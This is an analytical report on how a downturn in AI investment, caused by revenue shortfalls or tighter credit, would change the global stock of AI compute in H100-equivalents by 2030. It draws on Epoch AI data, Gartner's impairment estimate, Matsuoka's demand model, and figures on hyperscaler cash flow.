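# How a downturn in AI investment would change the stock of AI compute by 2030

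## The AI compute stock and the forecasts for 2030

The stock of AI compute is the total computing capacity of the AI chips in service at a given date. AI chips are processors built for machine learning calculations. Nvidia's data-center GPUs are the best known, and Google and Amazon design their own. Companies use the chips to train AI models and to run them for customers, so the stock limits how much training and running the world can do. The stock has multiplied since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, and in most forecasts it keeps growing through 2030.

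Those forecasts all depend on spending on chips and data centers continuing to rise. This spending is capital expenditure (capex), money that goes into long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Most of it comes from the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). A smaller part comes from neoclouds, companies such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out AI chips, usually bought with debt. If AI revenue fell short of these companies' expectations, or if lenders and shareholders lost patience with them, they would order fewer chips. Part of the effect on the compute stock by 2030 can be calculated, but the result depends on what analysts count.

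### What analysts count

AI chips differ widely in speed, so the stock of compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than by the number of chips. One H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, converts other chips to H100e by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, count as about 2.3 million H100e. In the sales tables that Epoch AI published in January 2026, Nvidia's older A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and the H20, a heavily downgraded version of the H100 for the Chinese market, counts as about 0.15.

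H100e measures a chip's theoretical speed. How much work a chip gets done also depends on its memory and its links to other chips, and newer chips have improved on those too. Jason Li's analysis, listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in November 2026, found that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks on their own) had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit capacity had grown 2.6 times. H100e can therefore understate how much more useful the stock has become, but it works well enough for estimating how much hardware a given amount of money adds.

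A bigger source of confusion is the difference between chips sold, chips installed and powered, and chips doing work. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of those were operational at that date if chips take one quarter to go from delivery to operation, or 12 million if they take two. In May 2025 CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months, and by the end of the year it had cut this to weeks, which favors the higher number. However, some sellers book a sale before the cloud company has the hardware. None of these totals measures utilization, the share of installed capacity that is doing work.

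In this report, the stock includes idle chips. A chip that its owner switches off for lack of customers still counts, and it can be switched back on the next day. A chip leaves the stock only when it is retired, meaning permanently removed from use.

### How the stock changes

Additions are the capacity of the new chips delivered in a given period. Two lines then describe everything that can happen to the stock:

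*next year's stock = this year's stock − retirements + additions*

*additions = chip spending × price-performance*

Price-performance is the computing capacity that one dollar of chip spending buys. If the stock is 100 units, 5 units are retired, and $50 is spent on chips at 2 units per dollar, next year's stock is 100 − 5 + (50 × 2) = 195 units.

The quarterly spending estimates that Epoch AI compiled for its study of chip performance per dollar add up to about $196 billion for 2025, when a million dollars bought roughly 80 H100e on average. Together, these figures imply that almost 16 million H100e were added that year. The separate estimate that the stock tripled to 20 million H100e during 2025 implies about 13 million. Both results come from Epoch AI's data, so the gap between them suggests how rough the estimates are. Chip spending is also smaller than capex, which includes servers,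 networking and buildings.

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more computing power each year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. This price-performance barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over sales. Epoch's longer-run average for GPUs is lower, at about 30% a year. The choice of rate matters for 2030 because a dollar would buy about 7.3 times as much compute after five years at 49%, but only 3.7 times as much at 30%.

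Epoch AI's database does not subtract retired chips, but this has had little effect on the total so far because most of the stock is new. At the growth rates above, chips sold in 2024 and 2025 made up around nine-tenths of everything sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips typically last probably three to six years. If growth slowed, chips reaching the end of their lives would make up a larger share of the stock, and retirements would start to matter.

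### Size, growth and ownership

The figure of 20 million H100e for the end of 2025 is already out of date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, gave an even older figure of "more than 15 million", which is still in circulation. It is close to the 16 million that Epoch AI later gave for sales up to September 2025.

Around 50 million H100e sold is a reasonable working figure for the end of 2026, based on two rough calculations. If the stock grows over the calendar year at the 2.6-fold rate that Li reported, it rises from 20 million to 52 million. If additions instead grow 2.5 times from the 13 million H100e added in 2025, in line with the recent trend, 2026 adds about 33 million, for a total of 53 million. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled its shipments of them from the second to the third quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100e, according to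 Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

These figures are estimates. Chip companies seldom disclose unit sales, so Epoch AI mostly calculates them by dividing a maker's revenue by estimated prices. The top of its 90% interval is typically about twice the bottom. Its Nvidia estimates can be checked against shipments up to October 2025, which the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hopper chips, compared with Huang's 4 million, and 2.5 million Blackwell chips, compared with his 3 million. This is accurate enough for discussing changes by a factor of two or three.

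Growth in additions to the stock of AI compute has slowed once already. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when the first rush for H100s began, additions grew at a rate of roughly sixfold a year. Juniewicz and You see some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect the lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales when its fiscal quarter ended in July.

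Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the total and Meta about a tenth. Owners and users are often different companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on and rent the rest. Because ownership is so concentrated, additions to the stock depend heavily on decisions at five companies. Their large profits from other businesses could help them keep buying chips in a downturn, but Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that capex was already consuming most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the buildout.

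### Baseline forecasts for 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, projects that installed capacity will grow 2.3 times a year and reach 600 million H100e by 2030. The method is trend extrapolation, which extends past growth unless there is a reason for it to stop. At that rate, the report's mid-2024 figure of 3.7 million H100e grows to 600 million around the middle of 2030.

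That number is a rough estimate. A footnote in the same report projects 2.6 × 10²³ operations per second for Nvidia's chips alone in 2030, which equals about 260 million H100s at the usual 10¹⁵ operations per second each. Nvidia supplies a little over 60% of the world's AI compute, so the footnote implies a world total closer to 430 million.

The report assumes that investment keeps growing. It finds companies' spending plans consistent with the trend until 2028, and argues that if AI developers' revenue keeps growing two- to threefold a year, it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 and could match the investment needed. It also lists what could break the trend, including a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, a broader economic downturn and war. The forecast of 600 million therefore assumes that AI investment does not crash.

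The forecast has also become easier to meet. Its trend line gives about 13 million H100e at the end of 2025, close to the 12 to 16 million running at the time and well below the 20 million sold. From 50 million at the end of 2026, the stock would have to double each year to reach 600 million by mid-2030, compared with its current growth of 2.6 times a year. Chip spending would have to rise by roughly 20% to 40% a year, depending on how fast price-performance is assumed to improve.

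Extending the latest growth rates gives a far higher number. If the stock grows 2.5 times a year, the 20 million H100e of 2025 would become about 2 billion by the end of 2030. Because price-performance improves by a factor of 1.49 a year, chip spending would have to grow by about 68% a year (2.5 / 1.49 ≈ 1.68). Hyperscaler capex has risen at almost that rate, about 70% a year. But Epoch AI expected total AI capex to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, nearly 1% of world output, and four more years of 68% growth would take it to about $8 trillion. Epoch AI also warned that rapid capex growth is not guaranteed after 2026, so the 2 billion is probably best treated as a high-end figure.

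The stock can also be projected from a spending forecast. The market research firm IDC expects AI infrastructure investment to grow about 33% a year, from $318 billion in 2025 to more than $1 trillion in 2029, according to a New York Times article that the chip newsletter *Weekly* quoted in July 2026. If chip spending follows that path and grows at the same rate in 2030, then starting from the compute added in 2025, the stock would reach roughly 500 million H100e by the end of 2030 if price-performance improves 30% a year, and roughly 800 million if it improves 49% a year. IDC's forecast may be too low, or its definition of AI infrastructure investment too narrow, since Epoch AI's count of capex approaches $1 trillion three years earlier.

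| Baseline | Growth in spending | Stock in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 report | "Keeps growing"; from late 2026, about 20–40% a year would be enough | 600 million H100e |
| Spending path from IDC, converted to chips | About 33% a year | 500–800 million H100e |
| Growth in additions since 2024, extended | About 68% a year | About 2 billion H100e |

Like the sales data, the conversions in the lower two rows exclude retirements. Differences in spending account for almost all of the gap between the rows. A claim that a downturn would "halve" the 2030 stock is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which row's figure would be halved.

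### Slower growth without a crash

An Epoch AI essay on lead times, the time between planning a new AI model and deploying it, gives a reason to expect growth to slow even if nothing goes wrong. Nobody knows what a thousandfold larger stock of compute would earn, and buying it all at once would be ruinous if the returns were disappointing. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Investors instead pay for perhaps ten times more compute, wait for the resulting products to reach customers, and look at the returns before deciding on the next step.

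Each tenfold increase in the size of an investment in compute adds about a year of lead time, because larger investments require slower kinds of construction. A lab that needs less than $30 million of compute can rent it almost at once. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year. A $3 billion investment requires a new data center, which takes one to two years to build. An investment of $10 billion to $30 billion requires a very large data center with its own power plant, which takes two to three years. An investment of $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five years.

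The essay applies this to OpenAI, which in mid-2025 probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. Simple extrapolation puts it at a trillion dollars around 2030. Including lead times delays that to about 2035, because each round of investment has to wait for the results of the previous one and the delays accumulate.

According to the essay, several things could weaken the effect. Better benchmarks might let investors judge returns before deployment. Companies can start on permits before the funding is in place, and xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, rather than the usual one to two years. The added delay per step could also be half as long as estimated. Finally, the calculation covers only one lab's stock. A lab can grow faster than the industry for a while by renting a larger share of existing compute, so the argument does not apply directly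 to the world total.

OpenAI has not followed the predicted curve so far. Its data-center power capacity tripled in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount, as Epoch AI reported. The predicted slowdown may still come, because the argument for it applies most strongly at the scale of new power plants and chip factories, which the industry is just reaching. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 implies that its power capacity will grow about 2.5 times a year, down from three.

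The effect of a downturn should be measured against a forecast that already allows for longer lead times, rather than against the extended trend. With longer lead times, chip spending still rises every year, but by a smaller percentage each time. In a downturn, spending falls, or buyers drop planned orders because they cannot pay or no longer expect a return. A slowdown in the growth of additions from 2.5 times a year to 1.8 could come entirely from construction schedules or a pause between chip generations, without any loss of investor confidence. If ordinary deceleration would have brought the 2030 stock to 600 million H100e anyway, comparing a crash with the extended trend's 2 billion would overstate the crash's effect by 1.4 billion H100e.

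## Revenue shortfalls: how much income the planned buildout needs

A demand shortfall occurs when data-center owners receive less revenue from AI over a given period than they need to recover their spending and earn the return their investors require. Its size depends on the period, the required return, which companies count as owners, and how much they build. Companies can therefore shrink a shortfall that analysts predict for 2030 by ordering fewer chips before then.

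### What "demand" can mean

People who discuss demand for AI may have any of four quantities in mind:

- the number of tasks that people do with AI
- the number of tokens that models process (a token is a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes)
- the hardware capacity that this processing takes
- the revenue that reaches the owners of the data centers

Three equations link them:

*tokens = tasks × tokens per task*

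*hardware need = tokens × hardware need per token*

*owners' revenue = tokens × price per token × share of the price that reaches the owners*

Any of these links can change. A company that gives a model shorter documents can do the same task with fewer tokens. If the company moves the work to its own computers, the number of tasks and tokens stays the same, but cloud companies lose the revenue.

Prices differ widely between models. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many companies' models. In late May 2026, Anthropic earned about 42% of the platform's revenue from about 11% of its tokens. Anthropic's most expensive class of model cost $25 to $30 per million output tokens, compared with 9 to 18 cents for DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model. If users switched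 from the Anthropic models to DeepSeek's, token counts could double while revenue almost vanished.

### Gartner's estimate

The most widely reported estimate of a shortfall comes from the technology research and advisory firm Gartner (2026), which said in October that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending could be at risk of impairment by the end of 2030. A company must record an impairment, or write-down, when an asset can no longer earn back its cost (Dina, 2026, *Gartner warns $3.5tn of AI infrastructure spending is at write-down risk*).

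Two news articles, Gibson (2026), in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*, and Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, lay out the premises:

1. AI providers spend nearly $1 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. Including 2025, the total is $7.5 trillion.
2. Through 2030, data-center owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue to cover this spending and its financing costs and to earn a 12% return. Gartner treats 12% as the hurdle rate, the lowest return that justifies an investment.
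3. Revenue from AI software, services and consumer products reaches $4.4 trillion by 2030, but no more than 30% of AI revenue counts toward the data centers. Through 2030, this comes to at most $3.6 trillion.
4. The owners therefore fall $4.9 trillion short, and they reach the 12% return at the end of 2032 at the earliest.

The $4.4 trillion in the third premise must be the revenue of a single year, although the wording could also mean the whole period. If it were the total for the period, 30% of it would be only $1.3 trillion, far less than $3.6 trillion. Older figures from the same firm confirm the single-year reading. Gartner (2025) put spending on AI services, AI software and generative models at about $0.6 trillion for 2025. If annual revenue grows steadily from there to $4.4 trillion in 2030, it adds up to about $12.1 trillion over the six years, and 30% of that is $3.6 trillion.

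Gartner projects a shortfall even though it expects AI sales to grow about 49% a year for five years. The shortfall comes from the return it requires and the small share of sales it credits to the data centers.

### How much depends on the hurdle

Adding 12% once to the $7.5 trillion of spending gives $8.4 trillion, close to the required $8.5 trillion. This suggests that Gartner's figure requires owners to recover all their spending by the end of 2030, including the price of chips installed that year. That is a strict test, since a chip bought in 2030 will earn most of its revenue later.

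A less demanding test spreads the cost of each purchase over its useful life. This example assumes that annual spending rises evenly from $1.2 trillion in 2027 to $1.8 trillion in 2030, and that companies write off each purchase in equal parts over five years, starting in the middle of the year they buy it. They write off about $3.6 trillion by the end of 2030. A 12% annual return on the value not yet written off adds about $1.4 trillion, so they need about $5 trillion in income. The shortfall shrinks from $4.9 trillion to $1.4 trillion. With a four-year life, companies would need about $5.5 trillion. Including electricity and staff would raise both totals, while accounting for buildings, which last much longer than chips, would lower them.

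On the less strict test, Gartner's $3.6 trillion of revenue would cover the wear on the equipment but leave no return. Investors would do poorly, but much better than if they lost $4.9 trillion.

Gartner's projected shortfall also depends on the cutoff date, because most of the gap opens before 2031, while owners are still paying for equipment that has hardly begun to earn revenue. According to Software Strategies Blog, an industry analyst's site, the Gartner study projects that owners will need more than $14 trillion in revenue through 2032 and receive no more than $8 trillion. Subtracting the figures through 2030 leaves about $5.5 trillion of required revenue in 2031 and 2032, against about $4.4 trillion of expected revenue.

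Gartner estimates that $3.5 trillion is at risk, but it does not predict that companies will write off that much. If equipment is depreciated over five years, purchases since 2025 would have a remaining book value of about $3.9 trillion at the end of 2030. Writing off $3.5 trillion would mean declaring almost all of that equipment worthless, which seems unlikely for chips that still have paying customers.

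### How much depends on the share

If owners received half of all AI revenue instead of 30%, they would collect about $6.1 trillion through 2030. That would pass the less demanding test, but they would need 70% of the revenue to meet Gartner's own hurdle.

A low share is reasonable because almost half of the $0.6 trillion for 2025 was services, much of it consulting, and consultants pass little of their income on to data centers. The 30% may even be too high for that year. It implies about $180 billion for data centers, while *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* puts AI vendors' disclosed revenue, converted to an annual rate, at only $100 billion to $135 billion. The same analysis lists figures for the 2025 "AI market" from $37 billion, for generative AI in US companies, to $1.478 trillion, for all AI spending worldwide, so a revenue share means little without a definition of the total.

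Data centers may also earn more than Gartner expects. Google and Meta use AI chips to improve search results and choose advertisements, and much of the resulting income may never be counted as AI revenue. AI developers spend far more than 30% of their revenue on compute. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is more than its revenue, and investors are paying the difference.

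That $50 billion also casts doubt on another Gartner figure. Gibson reports that Gartner expects spending on rented AI computing to grow from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030, too little for most providers to recover their investments. Gartner therefore predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030. But if OpenAI alone spends $50 billion in 2026, the forecast of $66 billion for the whole market in 2027 is either too low or covers only some kinds of rental. The prediction about neoclouds may still come true, but the spending forecast is weak support for it.

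Other firms' estimates vary too widely to establish how much revenue the buildout needs. The consulting firm Bain calculates that AI needs $6 trillion in annual revenue by 2031 and that existing uses could supply $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion, according to Open Magazine's *AI Needs $6 Trillion in Annual Revenue by 2031*. A year earlier, Bain estimated that AI would need $2 trillion by 2030 and fall $800 billion short, as Bloomberg's *An $800 Billion Revenue Shortfall Threatens AI Future, Bain Says* (2025) reported. Software Strategies Blog cites a much lower requirement from Goldman Sachs, $417 billion a year. These firms apply different financial tests to different sets of companies. Bain and Gartner agree that the planned buildout needs much more revenue than AI earns now, and more than they can trace to known uses.

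### Matsuoka's demand model

We cannot tell from a revenue shortfall whether the chips would be used. Satoshi Matsuoka, a supercomputing researcher at Japan's RIKEN institute, addressed this in July 2026 by comparing the growth of announced capacity with the growth of the hardware that AI use requires.

Matsuoka measures capacity by memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read data from memory, because this usually limits how fast a model can write. In his model, announced capacity grows by 45% in 2027, 40% in 2028 and 30% in 2029, which makes it 2.6 times larger after three years (1.45 × 1.40 × 1.30 ≈ 2.64). Meanwhile, better software and smaller models cut the hardware need per token by about 30% a year. The need for hardware therefore grows more slowly than the number of tokens:

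*growth in hardware need = growth in tokens × 0.7*

If tokens grow by a factor of 1.5 a year, the need for hardware grows by a factor of only 1.05 a year, or 1.16 over three years. If the chips were fully used at the start, utilization falls to about 45%. The table shows the same calculation for faster growth.

| Token growth per year | Growth in hardware need per year | Growth in need over three years | Need as a share of 2029 capacity |
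|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 1.05× | 1.16× | About 45% |
| 2× | 1.4× | 2.7× | About 100% |
| 2.5× | 1.75× | 5.4× | About 200% |

Matsuoka considers the buildout solvent, meaning that new capacity can pay for itself, if utilization stays at 90% or higher. That requires the need for hardware to grow at least 1.33 times a year. If efficiency gains cut the hardware needed per token by 30% a year, token use has to grow about 1.9 times a year (1.33 / 0.7). The required growth is 1.6 times a year with a 15% cut and 2.4 times with a 45% cut. Slower efficiency gains would help chip owners, and Matsuoka thinks the gains could slow because one of the main techniques, compressing the data a model keeps in memory while it writes, is already close to its theoretical limit.

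In Matsuoka's model, capacity grows 2.6 times in three years. That is much slower than in the baseline forecasts, where the compute stock would have to double every year to reach 600 million H100e by mid-2030. If memory bandwidth also doubled every year, the number of tokens would have to grow about 2.8 times a year to keep 90% of it busy. Keeping the forecast compute stock busy would therefore take considerably more demand than Matsuoka's threshold suggests. However, the model counts only the demand from running AI models. Training them also uses chips, which would make any glut smaller.

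### Four demand cases and five scenarios

Matsuoka then works out what four paths of token growth would mean for the announced capacity.

| Case | Token growth per year | Yearly efficiency gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 6×, slowing to 2× by 2030 | 30% | Need exceeds capacity twentyfold by 2031 |
| Base | 2.2× throughout | 30% (his baseline) | Chips stay almost fully busy through 2027, and supply tightens afterwards |
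| Downside | 3× in 2026, slowing to 1.1× by 2030 | 35% | Need peaks around 2028, and utilization falls below 60% in 2030 |
| Worst | 2.5×, slowing to 1.2× or less | 40% | Need peaks in 2027, and a crash follows in 2028 |

The base case follows a Goldman Sachs forecast that token use will grow 24-fold from 2026 to 2030. In the downside case, token use rises every year, but the amount of hardware needed still falls after 2028. If the hardware needed per token falls by 35% a year, token use has to grow by a factor of at least 1.54 a year (1 / 0.65) to keep the same number of chips in use.

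All four cases hold capacity at the announced level. Matsuoka notes that in practice owners would order more chips in the good cases and cancel orders in the bad ones. A utilization of 60% therefore shows how strong the pressure to cancel would be, and cancellations would probably keep actual utilization above that level.

Matsuoka also assigns probabilities to five broader scenarios. He gives 25% to a "commoditization crash", in which token growth falls below about 1.7 times a year or cheap models drag down the prices of the best ones, and companies write down their most expensive hardware. He gives another 25% to owners of older, paid-off chips setting low prices and driving out newcomers, 20% to demand growing fast enough to absorb the whole buildout, 18% to profits moving to companies that coordinate models and sell reliability, and 12% to a split between Western and Chinese markets.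 These probabilities are his judgments, not outputs of the model. His estimate for the crash began at 15%, rose to 30% over several revisions, and fell to 25% after outside reviewers objected that the newest evidence covered only a few weeks.

### Why token counts can mislead

Measured token growth in mid-2026 was far above the threshold. Google processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, seven times as many as a year earlier, and OpenRouter's volume grew four- to sixfold. Matsuoka gives five reasons to discount such numbers:

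- Google and others insert AI summaries into search results and office software that nobody asked for, so the counts partly reflect product strategy.
- Some of OpenRouter's growth comes from customers who previously bought directly from AI developers.
- Some companies, especially in China's price war, sell tokens below cost, and part of this demand would disappear at normal prices.
- AI agents use about 15 times as many tokens per request, and much of this is the same text read again and again.
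- The growth rates come from the steepest part of the agent boom, and companies tend to publish token counts when the numbers are spectacular.

After correcting for these, he puts underlying growth at two to three times a year rather than four to seven. The correction is a rough judgment, but it lowers demand from well above the threshold to around it.

Companies had also begun to ration tokens. Some used up their annual AI budgets within months, and in one survey Matsuoka cites, roughly 60% of companies said they were limiting AI spending. They set budgets, trimmed the text they gave to models and sent simple work to cheaper ones. Matsuoka treats this mainly as an efficiency gain, since companies may do more tasks with fewer tokens each. Data-center owners would still sell less capacity unless the number of tasks grew fast enough to offset the drop in tokens per task. His data end in June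 2026, and he wanted two more quarters of evidence before deciding how strong the effect was.

### Demand in late 2026

So far, the later evidence shows no sign of a glut. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, described the company as largely sold out through 2027. Prices for older Nvidia chips rose 30% to 50% in one quarter. Oracle had 97.9% of its GPUs in use and renewed expiring contracts at 20% higher prices. CoreWeave's quarterly revenue rose 168% in a year to $3.66 billion, and Oracle's cloud infrastructure revenue rose 121% to $7.39 billion.

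The prices of older chips are probably the best evidence of demand, since executives have an interest in describing it as strong. If token rationing had left much capacity idle, the oldest chips should have been among the first to get cheaper. Despite strong demand, CoreWeave still lost $1.27 per share in the quarter.

The evidence from revenue at the two largest AI developers is more mixed. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune described in November. Its quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Fortune cited in December. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

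At these rates, the two companies have combined revenue of almost $120 billion a year, though Anthropic's figure includes the full value of sales through partners. Under the less demanding test above, data-center owners would need about $1.7 trillion of income in 2030. If OpenAI and Anthropic were the owners' only source of income and paid them all of their revenue, that revenue would have to roughly double every year until then. Both companies have recently grown faster than that over a full year, but the last few months show that such growth can slow quickly.

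### Why a shortage now can precede a glut

In late 2026, customers are competing for a stock of about 50 million H100e. On the baseline forecasts, owners will need customers for 600 million or more by 2030. So CoreWeave can sell all its capacity for 2027 and still have trouble finding customers for what it builds for 2029.

A shortage can also end quickly. If the need for hardware exceeded capacity by 30% at the end of 2026 and then grew by only 5% a year, Matsuoka's 45% increase in capacity would eliminate the shortage within a year. By 2029, utilization would be about 57%. A shortage at the start makes the owners' position only slightly safer, because tokens would still have to grow by a factor of about 1.75 a year to keep 90% of the chips busy in 2029, compared with 1.9 without the shortage.

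Chips may earn less than the planned buildout needs even if all of them are in use, because current rental prices reflect scarcity and could fall as capacity grows. If capacity grew 2.6-fold, rent per unit fell by 60% and every chip was rented, owners' total revenue would rise by only about 4%.

Timing adds to the risk. Matsuoka writes that companies are now making their final decisions on capacity for 2028 and 2029, when they can see the current shortage but don't know what demand will be in those years. He also points out that efficiency gains are permanent, while rapid growth in demand can stop. Some of today's demand depends on investors who cover AI developers' losses, so it could shrink if credit markets tightened.

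### From weak returns to fewer orders

An impairment lowers the recorded value of a company's chips but doesn't remove any of them. A chip written down from $30,000 to $10,000 runs as fast as before, and the company still gains by running it as long as customers pay more than the cost of electricity and upkeep. If a neocloud fails or sells itself to a larger company, its chips normally pass to a new owner. Gartner's predictions of write-downs and vanishing neoclouds could therefore both come true without reducing the stock of compute.

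A revenue shortfall affects the stock of AI compute through the next round of purchases. A company that expected a 12% return on its last data center and is earning 2% will probably delay the next one, make it smaller, or cancel it. Companies then spend less on chips and add less compute, even if they retire old chips at the same rate.

Gartner's revenue forecast gives a rough idea of how far spending might fall. On the gentler test, $3.6 trillion of revenue through 2030 would support spending of about $770 billion a year from 2027 to 2030, assuming a smaller buildout earned the same revenue. Over those four years, spending would total about half of the planned $6 trillion, and each year it would be roughly a quarter below what companies are spending in 2026.

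Some investors already expect cuts of this size. Thoelcke quotes Stephanie Link of the investment firm Hightower, who said in November 2026 that spending on data centers through 2030 might be $3 trillion to $4 trillion instead of the $7 trillion she had projected. Other forecasts are higher. According to S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), analysts expect five hyperscalers alone to spend another $5.3 trillion by 2030. Goldman Sachs projects that annual AI capex will rise from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, but it bases this on forecasts of Nvidia's sales, not on a forecast of how much people will use AI. If weak returns led companies to order fewer chips, those sales forecasts would fall, and so would Goldman's projection.

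## Tighter credit and falling share prices: how they reach chip orders

A company may have to cut its chip orders even while customers rent every chip it owns, because it buys new chips partly with money from lenders and shareholders. The technology analyst Ben Thompson warned in summer 2026 that lenders could tighten their terms while data centers were still sold out, according to SiliconANGLE's *Did Nvidia's Jensen Huang just make the AI buildout too big* (2026). Something close to this happened that autumn, when CoreWeave's borrowing costs soared and AI shares fell sharply although demand for compute stayed strong.

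### Share prices, interest rates and refused loans

A company that pays for chips from its profits can place the same order after its share price falls, because the fall doesn't reduce its cash. The fall matters more to a company that wants to sell new shares. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) notes that Anthropic lowered the valuation it was seeking for its stock-market listing from $2 trillion to between $1.3 trillion and $1.5 trillion. To raise $50 billion, for example, it would have to sell 3.6% of the company at $1.4 trillion, compared with 2.5% at $2 trillion. Existing owners would give up a slightly larger share, but Anthropic could still pay for its compute. Calling off a share sale altogether has a much larger effect on orders.

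A rise in interest rates affects new loans, while companies with fixed-rate debt keep paying the old rate until they have to refinance. A higher rate raises the rent that newly purchased chips must earn, so companies drop purchases that would no longer be profitable.

Lenders can stop a purchase by refusing to lend, even if it would have been profitable at almost any interest rate. Often they still lend but cover a smaller share of the price. A neocloud with $1 billion of its own money can buy $10 billion of chips if lenders cover 90% of the cost, but only $3.3 billion if they cover 70%. Its order shrinks by two-thirds even if the interest rate stays the same.

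### A $1 billion purchase at 7% and at 15%

In June 2026, the developer Applied Digital sold junk bonds (bonds rated below investment grade) at 7% to pay for a data center for CoreWeave, down from 10% the previous November (Stan 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). By mid-October, CoreWeave's own bonds yielded 15%. The two bonds carry different risks, but their rates can illustrate how such a change affects a chip purchase.

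Suppose a neocloud borrows the full price of $1 billion of chips and repays it in equal yearly payments over five years, after which the chips are worth nothing. With an interest rate *r* and *n* years, the payment is:

*yearly payment = loan × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)*

The table assumes that electricity, staff and space cost another $100 million a year. It also assumes that $1 billion buys 80,000 H100e, the average for 2025, and that customers rent them around the clock.

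| | At 7% | At 15% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly loan payment | $244 million | $298 million | 22% |
| Loan payment per H100e-hour | 35 cents | 43 cents | 22% |
| Total rent needed per year | $344 million | $398 million | 16% |

Doubling the interest rate raises the rent the neocloud needs to charge by only about a sixth, because most of each payment goes toward the chips. In a shortage, it might be able to charge that much more, since prices have recently risen by more than that even for older chips.

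But a neocloud can't raise the rent it charges to cover higher financing costs, because it competes with hyperscalers that borrow more cheaply. If the market rent for these chips is $360 million a year, the purchase earns $16 million a year when financing costs 7% and loses $38 million a year when it costs 15%. At 15%, the neocloud would drop the order, and a hyperscaler might well buy the same chips.

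### Why hyperscalers now need outside money

Until recently, hyperscalers could pay for their data centers from operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before any investment. In June 2026, Epoch AI compared this cash flow with cash capex at five hyperscalers, using their quarterly filings from the second quarter of 2023 through the first quarter of 2026. Capex had been growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If both trends continued, the companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capex, would fall to zero around the third quarter of 2026.

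Oracle was already spending more than its operations brought in, and Amazon was reaching that point at the time of the analysis. If the trends continued, Alphabet would reach it in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028. Amazon's twelve-month free cash flow had fallen from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion by the first quarter, even though its operating cash flow had grown 30%, according to The Next Web (2026).

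The combined date is uncertain by about a quarter either way. Starting the cash flow trend at a different quarter can move it anywhere from the second to the fourth quarter of 2026, and adjusting for Amazon's strong holiday season delays it by about a quarter. Epoch AI also left out new finance leases, which commit a company to future payments but require little cash at first.

Third-quarter results suggest that the squeeze came at least as early as these trends implied. In October, The Next Web reported that the buildout had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, ahead of Epoch AI's dates for both. The five companies' combined free cash flow may still have been positive, because Microsoft's surplus could have covered the others' deficits. *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026) reports that Microsoft's capex for the quarter was $45.2 billion, below its forecast of more than $50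 billion, because other companies delivered data-center capacity late.

A company can have negative free cash flow and still be profitable. All five companies remain profitable, and all except Oracle hold large cash reserves, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. They can also raise very large sums from investors. Alphabet recently sold $85 billion of new shares. But their dependence on investors would grow quickly. If capex and cash flow were equal today and kept growing at 70% and 23% a year, outside money would have to cover 28% of capex after one year and 48% after two.

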